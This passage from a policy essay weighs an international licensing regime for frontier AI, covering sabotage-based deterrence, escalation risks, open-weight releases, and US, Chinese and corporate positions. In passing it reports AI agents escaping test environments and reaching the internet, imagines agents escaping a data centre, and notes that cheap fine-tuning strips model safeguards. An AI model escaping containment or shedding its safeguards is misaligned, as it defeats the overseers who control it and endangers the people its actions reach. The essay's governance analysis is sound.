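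Designers could reduce these dangers by letting small groups of chips run without a permit, so that a refusal would stop large training runs but not most everyday services. Engineers would first have to make the lock hard to break, and even then it would not control the millions of chips already in use. Finke hopes that states will build such a system but assumes that they have not. Without it, he expects great powers to comply mainly to protect their reputations.

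### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose a threat that does not need the violator's consent. Under "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, states would sabotage any rival's attempt to achieve AI dominance. They could begin with covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and finally wider hostilities. The rival would have a chance to back down at each step. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney separates the claim that countries already face this threat from the claim that they should want to preserve it, since countries might sabotage one another whether or not this makes anyone safer.

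The case for MAIM is that frontier projects are hard to protect. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the data centres are too large and hot to hide easily underground, most laboratories have poor security, and the chip supply chain is fragile. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists precedents, including Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's. It adds that MAIM could be stable only if each side could see what the other was doing and sabotage it.

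Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, object that a government would lose its AI programme whether it obeyed the threat or suffered the attack. This makes L very small in the violator's calculation. If the violator stood to lose only an investment of 5 and to gain 160, the chance of successful sabotage would have to exceed 97% to deter it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that gradual attacks would still slow the project, force its owner to spend money on protection and reveal its intentions. This is a good reason to expect delay, but a weaker one to expect the government to give up.

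Sabotage may not even cause much delay. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) reports that Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have, and that players in war games about AI regularly sabotaged each other's projects but never halted them. To make the threat of sabotage strong enough to deter, states might have to threaten targets unrelated to AI, which would bring them closer to war.

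They would also need to agree on what would provoke an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest fully automated AI research as the trigger, and think states would have months or years to respond before it produced superintelligence. Some critics think this could take only days or weeks. MIRI adds that automation may increase so gradually that no single step seems to justify an attack. MIRI would prefer an earlier limit on advanced chip production or on large concentrations of chips, which other states could monitor more easily. A licensing threshold could provide such a limit.

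#### The danger of escalation

Nuclear deterrence is a poor guide to how safe this would be. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* calculates when a nuclear first strike would pay. Let π be the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal before it can retaliate, I the cost of the attack and D the damage from retaliation. The prize must then be worth more than

(I + (1 − π) × D) / π

If I is 10, D is 1,000 and π is 10%, the prize must exceed 9,100. If π rises to 90%, it only has to exceed about 122. Each side is therefore safer when the other can reliably strike back. But a country that had fallen far behind in AI might be unable to retaliate at all, so it would have to attack before its rival finished. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM relies on acting first. Relying on this encourages governments to attack early, when they know least about what the rival has built.

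They argue that the race itself creates this danger, and that agreed steps and better inspections would reduce it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also describes deterrence as promising because it could slow both sides. But it warns that if projects became well protected against hacking and other sabotage, states could threaten them only with missiles, and might risk nuclear escalation.

An attack can also destroy information that other states need. Since Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, inspectors have been unable to verify the country's stockpile of 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%. If all of it were enriched to 60%, it would contain more than ten times the IAEA's significant quantity. Bombing Marovia's data centre might stop Fennmark's run, but inspectors could lose track of any chips and partly trained models that survived. An attack on a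 country with nuclear weapons could also be more dangerous than the model it was meant to stop.

### States that leave or never join

Marovia might prefer to leave the treaty lawfully, after giving notice, and then allow the run. North Korea's disputed withdrawal shows why the treaty should settle in advance what a departing state may keep. The treaty could require the state to return or disable any chips it had obtained as a member, and to leave them under inspection until it did. Otherwise a country could join, build up its computing power with the members' help and then leave.

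A country that never joined could attract developers by offering cheap electricity and no licensing, much as mining companies now seek American permits for the international seabed. Finke expects members to pressure countries that stay out, because the risks would affect everyone. Members can also control their own companies, wherever those companies train models.

The American rule of November 2026 is a useful model because it depends on where a data centre's customer or the customer's parent company has its headquarters, as well as where the chips are. Under a similar international rule, Fennmark could not avoid the licensing requirement just by renting computers abroad. It would also have to move its headquarters and ownership, and suppliers could refuse to send chips to the country it moved to.

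Developers who are refused a licence currently have few other countries to move to. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance and China about 15%. A small country outside the agreement would need years of imports before it could host many frontier projects. For the same reason, an agreement could achieve little if either the United States or China stayed out.

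### Open-weight models

If Fennmark finished its model and published the weights, penalties would come too late. Governments would easily detect a public release, but anyone could have copied the weights within hours. Fining Fennmark and ordering websites to remove the files would slow their spread but not retrieve the copies people had already downloaded.

Fennmark also could not repair the model's safeguards for everyone. The UK AI Security Institute, as cited by Gomes, found that training on a few dozen examples can remove safeguards within minutes. Whoever licenses the release of weights would therefore have to assume that some users will disable any protection.

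Gomes argues that restricting access to models may reduce safety. Most countries cannot train a frontier model, and only 30 have public cloud centres with the necessary type of chip. Open-weight models let them build their own services and keep sensitive data within their borders. If governments restrict these models without offering an alternative, people may turn to unapproved tools or to foreign providers with less oversight. Gomes cites chip smuggling and a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited AI tools.

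This is a strong argument against restricting ordinary models, but a weaker one against refusing the release of an exceptionally dangerous one. The evidence shows that people evade restrictions, but it doesn't show that they do as much harm as they would with unrestricted access. Employees who use a forbidden chatbot are very different from someone planning a cyberattack. Gomes acknowledges that the weights that give countries independence also let users remove the safeguards.

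Gomes also notes that closed models have a similar weakness, since researchers removed one model's safeguards for less than $0.20 through its developer's service for adapting models. But a developer can withdraw that service or cut off a customer. It has no such control over an open model once someone has downloaded the weights. Gomes would prefer to make open models safer through checks built into chips. These could help in large data centres, but small models can already run on consumer computers without them.

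An authority could refuse to let Fennmark publish the weights and still require it to offer affordable, monitored access to countries that would otherwise have none. Gomes expects more activity to stay where auditors can see it if such alternatives exist. But the users would still depend on a foreign company whose government could cut them off.

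## Whether the major powers would accept it

A licensing system would need both the United States and China, which together have most of the world's AI computing power. Neither has asked for one. The American government has repeatedly rejected international control of AI. The Chinese government wants the UN at the centre of AI governance but has not offered to let an outside body refuse to license a Chinese model. In 2026 both moved towards cooperation, but mostly with each other rather than through the UN.

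### The United States

In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House director of science and technology policy, told the Security Council that the United States rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. A transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025) shows that he also dismissed existential risk as an ideological fixation and argued that too much regulation would make tyranny more likely.

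Kratsios did not object to other countries following American rules. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* cites an American order on AI exports that seeks worldwide adoption of American technology, standards and governance models. Kratsios rejected global governance again in New Delhi in February 2026, warning against "bureaucracies and centralised control", as quoted in AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026).

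By September 2026 several AI agents had escaped from tests, and calls for regulation were growing. President Trump responded with a voluntary accord, which Elon Musk and the leaders of Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia signed on 29 September. According to Israel National News' *Tech giants sign AI safety agreement backed by Trump*, each company promised internal controls on its models, a team to check them, an outside assessment and a board committee to see that problems are fixed. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The signatories wrote that it might eventually make sense to put these measures into law, according to MK.ru's *Трамп и главы компаний подписали «морально обязывающие» соглашения о добровольном контроле ИИ* (2026). Until then, if Fennmark signed, its own directors would decide whether the run on 1 March was safe enough, and could go ahead even if an outside assessor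 objected.

On 26 September, after a state visit by the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, Trump said that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more and saw no reason to share it.

Trump's tone changed somewhat in November. At a summit in Shenzhen he still opposed "any form of globalist regulation" (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). Back in Washington, he said that the technology "may be too super" and that he and Xi would agree on "joint guardrails" (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)). These positions are compatible because his government objects mainly to international bodies, so it could agree on limits directly with China. A treaty run by the two countries, like MIRI's draft, would fit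 this view better than a UN agency, but Trump has given no sign that he would admit Chinese inspectors to American data centres.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence without waiting for the new year, VOA reported. A Democratic Congress could pass a national licensing law, though Trump could veto it. Congress cannot make him negotiate an international agreement. If he did negotiate one, he could submit it as a treaty, which would need Republican votes in the Senate, or ask both houses to approve it by simple majority, as Richard Nixon did with the 1972 limits on Soviet and American missiles.

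### China

In July 2025, China published a Global AI Governance Action Plan and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. The plan favours common standards, safety testing and help for developing countries, with the UN as the main channel. It does not propose an international body that could refuse permission for a model.

Ma Zhaoxu, China's executive vice foreign minister, explained the approach to the Security Council that September. He wanted AI to remain under human control and supported rules based on "broad consensus", which would give China a say in each one. He also opposed technological barriers and the cutting of supply chains, a clear reference to American chip controls. China would see a licensing treaty that punished violators by withholding chips as another such barrier.

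Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control at the White House in September, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026), and again in Shenzhen. The phrase commits China to very little, because it leaves open who would check that humans are in control. The Chinese government could argue that its own filing system already provides such control.

China could also lose out if open-weight models required licences. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that China is using open-source AI to win over other countries. According to Asia Times, 28 countries, most of them in the global South, formed AI partnerships with China at a Shanghai conference in July 2026. An international authority with the power to refuse the release of weights could block one of China's best offers to these partners.

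Some Chinese scholars want cooperation on a smaller scale. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) argues that practical safety work should go on alongside competition. A Tsinghua University scholar quoted by the newsletter aisafetychina calls a sweeping framework with the United States unrealistic. She would start with exchanges on safety testing, joint exercises, shared terminology and a way to communicate about incidents.

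### What the two countries have agreed

The American and Chinese presidents discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed that their governments would hold talks, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials met in September for the first official talks on AI in more than two years. Both governments then published short accounts of what the presidents had agreed at the White House.

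| 2026 | In writing | What officials said |
|---|---|---|
| May, Beijing | Nothing signed | China's foreign ministry: the two governments will hold talks on AI |
| September, Washington | Both governments: a dialogue on risks and benefits, with another exchange in November, and a channel for AI incidents | Trump: no brakes. Kratsios: dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" |
| November, Shenzhen | China's state news agency: Xi wants the two countries to keep AI under human control | Trump: "joint guardrails". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent: humans must be involved in military decisions that use AI |

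The September texts, as quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name. According to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), the American text does not define an incident. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) adds that it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

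Even so, the channel could be useful. If Fennmark's agents broke into a Chinese hospital network by accident, its government could quickly explain that this was not an attack. But the channel would not require anyone to ask permission before training the agents.

The November agreements are weaker still. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that both presidents wanted a human involved in any major military operation, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. In November 2024, by contrast, the White House stated in writing that President Biden and Xi wanted humans to control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Nobody has published details of Trump's guardrails, so it is not known whether they would restrict a training run.

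A related agreement shows how slowly such promises can turn into documents. In September the United States and China agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing military crises. Their armed forces were still working on the text in November, and differing views within the American government had slowed them, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December.

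Each side also suspects the other's motives. Trump said in September that China wanted to stop American progress. Chinese commentators cited by Asia Times believed that Washington asked for talks because it feared losing its lead, and expected it to tighten its controls further. Washington did tighten them on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

### Europe, the middle powers and developing states

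European governments are more open to international rules. The European Commission has signed the Norwegian-Finnish call for a new institution. At the Security Council in 2025, France asked for a common system of governance and warned against rival sets of rules. Greece compared the task with building institutions to govern nuclear energy. Britain put more weight on resilience, meaning that societies should learn to use AI safely. France, Greece and Britain did not ask for an international licence.

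Many middle powers would gain from international licensing, because they face the risks of frontier models but have little control over them. Panama told the Council that the world urgently needed an international regulatory framework with independent audits. South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, wanted countries to cooperate even while competing for their national interests.

Russia opposed giving the Council a leading role. Its representative said Western states were over-represented there and might try to preserve their technological lead. He asked who would decide which uses of AI were responsible, and suspected it would be a small group of countries. Russia does support a coordinating role for the UN as a whole. But it could veto a licensing rule in the Council even if the United States and China agreed on one.

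Developing states fear exclusion from AI more than regulation. Somalia's president warned the Council of "digital colonialism". Algeria's foreign minister said Africa had 18% of the world's people but only 1% of its capacity to store and process data. Pakistan said AI must not become a tool of coercion or technological monopoly.

Licensing could make this inequality permanent. Suppose a treaty banned new training runs above 10^26 FLOP from 2028. American and Chinese companies could keep using the larger models they had already trained, but a Nigerian company could never train one. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly recognises only five states as nuclear powers, those that had tested a weapon before 1967. India has always refused to join, partly because it considers this distinction discriminatory.

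The usual answer is to share the benefits. The Non-Proliferation Treaty promises its members access to peaceful nuclear technology, and many AI proposals include a similar offer. China told the Council that it would provide 200 training programmes on AI and the digital economy for developing countries. The United States offers to export complete packages of AI technology. Training and sales are useful, but neither gives a country a right to computing power. KJZZ reported that Trump has also said he will not allow American companies to build data centres abroad, which would make computing power harder to share.

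A treaty could make sharing the benefits a condition of the licence. If Fennmark had to give a common pool 2% of the compute for its run of 10^26 FLOP, the pool would receive 2 × 10^24 FLOP, or about six days' work for 10,000 H100 chips. Fifty such licences would give the pool as much compute as one frontier run. The pool would support a good deal of research and many smaller models, but it would not bring poor countries up to the level of the leaders. Developing states would be wise to ask for a fixed share in the treaty itself, since a fund that depends on donations can run out once they have signed.

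Yejin Choi of Stanford University suggested another way to narrow the gap, telling the Council that researchers should develop smaller models that learn from less data. This would help countries that cannot afford large training runs, but it would also let more developers build capable models below any compute threshold.

### The companies

In May 2023 Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI proposed an authority like the IAEA for superintelligence projects above a threshold of capability or resources such as compute. It would inspect systems, require audits, test whether they met safety standards and restrict their deployment. Projects below the threshold would not need licences. This is one of the clearest requests by a leading developer for international control of its own work.

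In 2026 Altman, Musk and Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower development. OpenAI also showed that a developer can stop. Israel National News reported that in September the company halted training and testing of its most advanced models after one escaped a test environment and reached the open internet. OpenAI also decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not meet its safety requirements. OpenAI alone would decide when to resume training, a decision that a licensing authority would take over.

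Jensen Huang, who signed the September accord as Nvidia's chief executive, opposes a slowdown, as does Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Huang sees no conflict between innovation and safety, according to MK.ru. But Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote in November that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. He wanted researchers to change direction but did not call for licensing.

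Commercial interests explain some of these positions. Nvidia would probably sell fewer chips if regulators refused to license large training runs. A developer that wants to slow down would lose less if its rivals had to slow down too. The calls for restraint may still be sincere. They make it more likely that some leading companies would accept a law, but they are weak evidence that the law would be good.

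### One gatekeeper or none

Governments would compete to control an authority that could stop any frontier model. A coalition that dominated its council could hold back a rival's companies, and if regulators everywhere relied on the authority's approval, they would all share its mistakes. These risks are good reasons to take the American and Russian objections seriously, whatever other motives lie behind them.

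But power can also concentrate without a gatekeeper. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, warned the Council that advanced AI could give a few companies, countries or individuals disproportionate economic, political or military power. In the Anthropic case in June, one government's order cut off users around the world.

How dangerous the authority would be depends on its powers beyond licensing. If it could only grant or refuse licences, wrongly approving Fennmark's run would leave the world roughly where it would have been without an authority, apart from some false confidence. Wrongly refusing the run would deny people the benefits of the model until Fennmark won an appeal. An authority that also ran the only frontier laboratory, or controlled access to everyone's chips, could do far more harm. The case for a licensing authority is therefore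 strongest when its powers are narrow and companies can appeal against its decisions.

### Whether a licence would protect incumbents

If an application costs $20 million in tests, security and legal fees, it adds 2% to the cost of a $1 billion training run but 40% to the cost of a $50 million one. Large companies can also lend regulators their experts, who may then write criteria that suit their employers. A developer that already sells a licensed model may welcome slow reviews of its competitors' models.

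Supporters reply that a high threshold would exempt small developers, and that few companies can afford frontier training anyway. An authority could charge fees in proportion to the size of the training run and pay for new entrants' tests. These measures would cover most of the cost, but they would do less to reduce the advantage of companies that trained large models before the rules began. Existing models should therefore have to pass the same tests as new ones, though this might make licensing less attractive to leading companies.

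### Whether treaties take too long

Past negotiations have taken anything from a few months to more than a decade.

| Agreement | From first talks or proposal to final text | From final text to entry into force |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | 3 months | 18 months |
| IAEA Statute, 1956 | Nearly 3 years | 9 months |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Nearly 5 years | Under 3 months |
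| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | About 3 years from the first American draft | 20 months |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 9 months | 15 months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | About 12 years | About 4½ years |

Even the fastest of these took 21 months in all. If efficiency improved tenfold each year, the compute needed for a given ability would fall to about a fiftieth of its original level in that time.

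Negotiators can move quickly when few countries are involved and leaders want a result. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed on a partial nuclear test ban in ten days in July 1963, after years of failed talks about a broader ban. States can also agree to apply a treaty provisionally before it enters into force. The United States and China could begin by notifying each other of large training runs, and add limits and other members later. But a faster procedure would not resolve the disagreement about what to do, which causes much of the delay in AI governance.

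### Whether to enforce national law instead

AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that studies automated decision-making, argues that enforcing national law would be better. National authorities already have courts, inspectors and the power to fine companies. A distant treaty can also give a government an excuse to put off unpopular decisions at home. The EU can order a developer to withdraw a dangerous model from its market now, even if the United States and China never reach an agreement.

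The strongest reply is that a country can enforce its laws perfectly and still be harmed by a model trained elsewhere. Brazil could refuse to let Fennmark sell its model there, but it could not stop Fennmark's agents escaping from a data centre in Marovia.

Enforcing national law now would build the institutions that a treaty would need, because most workable international designs rely on national regulators to examine applications and punish violations. It would also show whether a government was serious, since a state that does not enforce its own AI law is unlikely to enforce an international one.

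### What has moved rivals to accept limits

A shared scare has helped rival powers reach agreement before. After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war, they agreed on a hotline in June 1963 and on the partial test ban that July. The AI incidents of 2026 have already helped to produce a communication channel, but they frightened governments far less than the missile crisis did, and neither country has yet accepted a limit on training.

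Rivals have also found limits easier to accept when neither expected to win the race. By 1972 the Soviet Union had roughly caught up with the United States in long-range missiles, and both agreed to stop building launchers. Trump, by contrast, believes the United States is well ahead in AI and can stay there. Bessent called keeping the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. As long as Washington thinks this way, it will see a common limit as giving up an advantage, and China may suspect that the limit is meant to keep it behind.

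Governments have usually agreed to limits they could check. The 1963 treaty left out underground nuclear tests because the two sides could not agree on inspections, and the 1972 agreement relied on each country's own satellites. Large data centres are visible from space, so governments could partly check the biggest training runs. They could not check smaller sites, or what a company does with a model it already has.

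A shared interest in keeping dangerous technology from others may be the easiest condition to meet. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union were rivals, but neither wanted more countries to have nuclear weapons, so they worked together on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Today both the United States and China have reason to keep the most dangerous AI away from terrorists and criminals. China raised that danger at the Security Council, and American officials proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. An agreement on this basis could come sooner than one that restrained the two countries themselves, but developing states would have good reason to distrust it.
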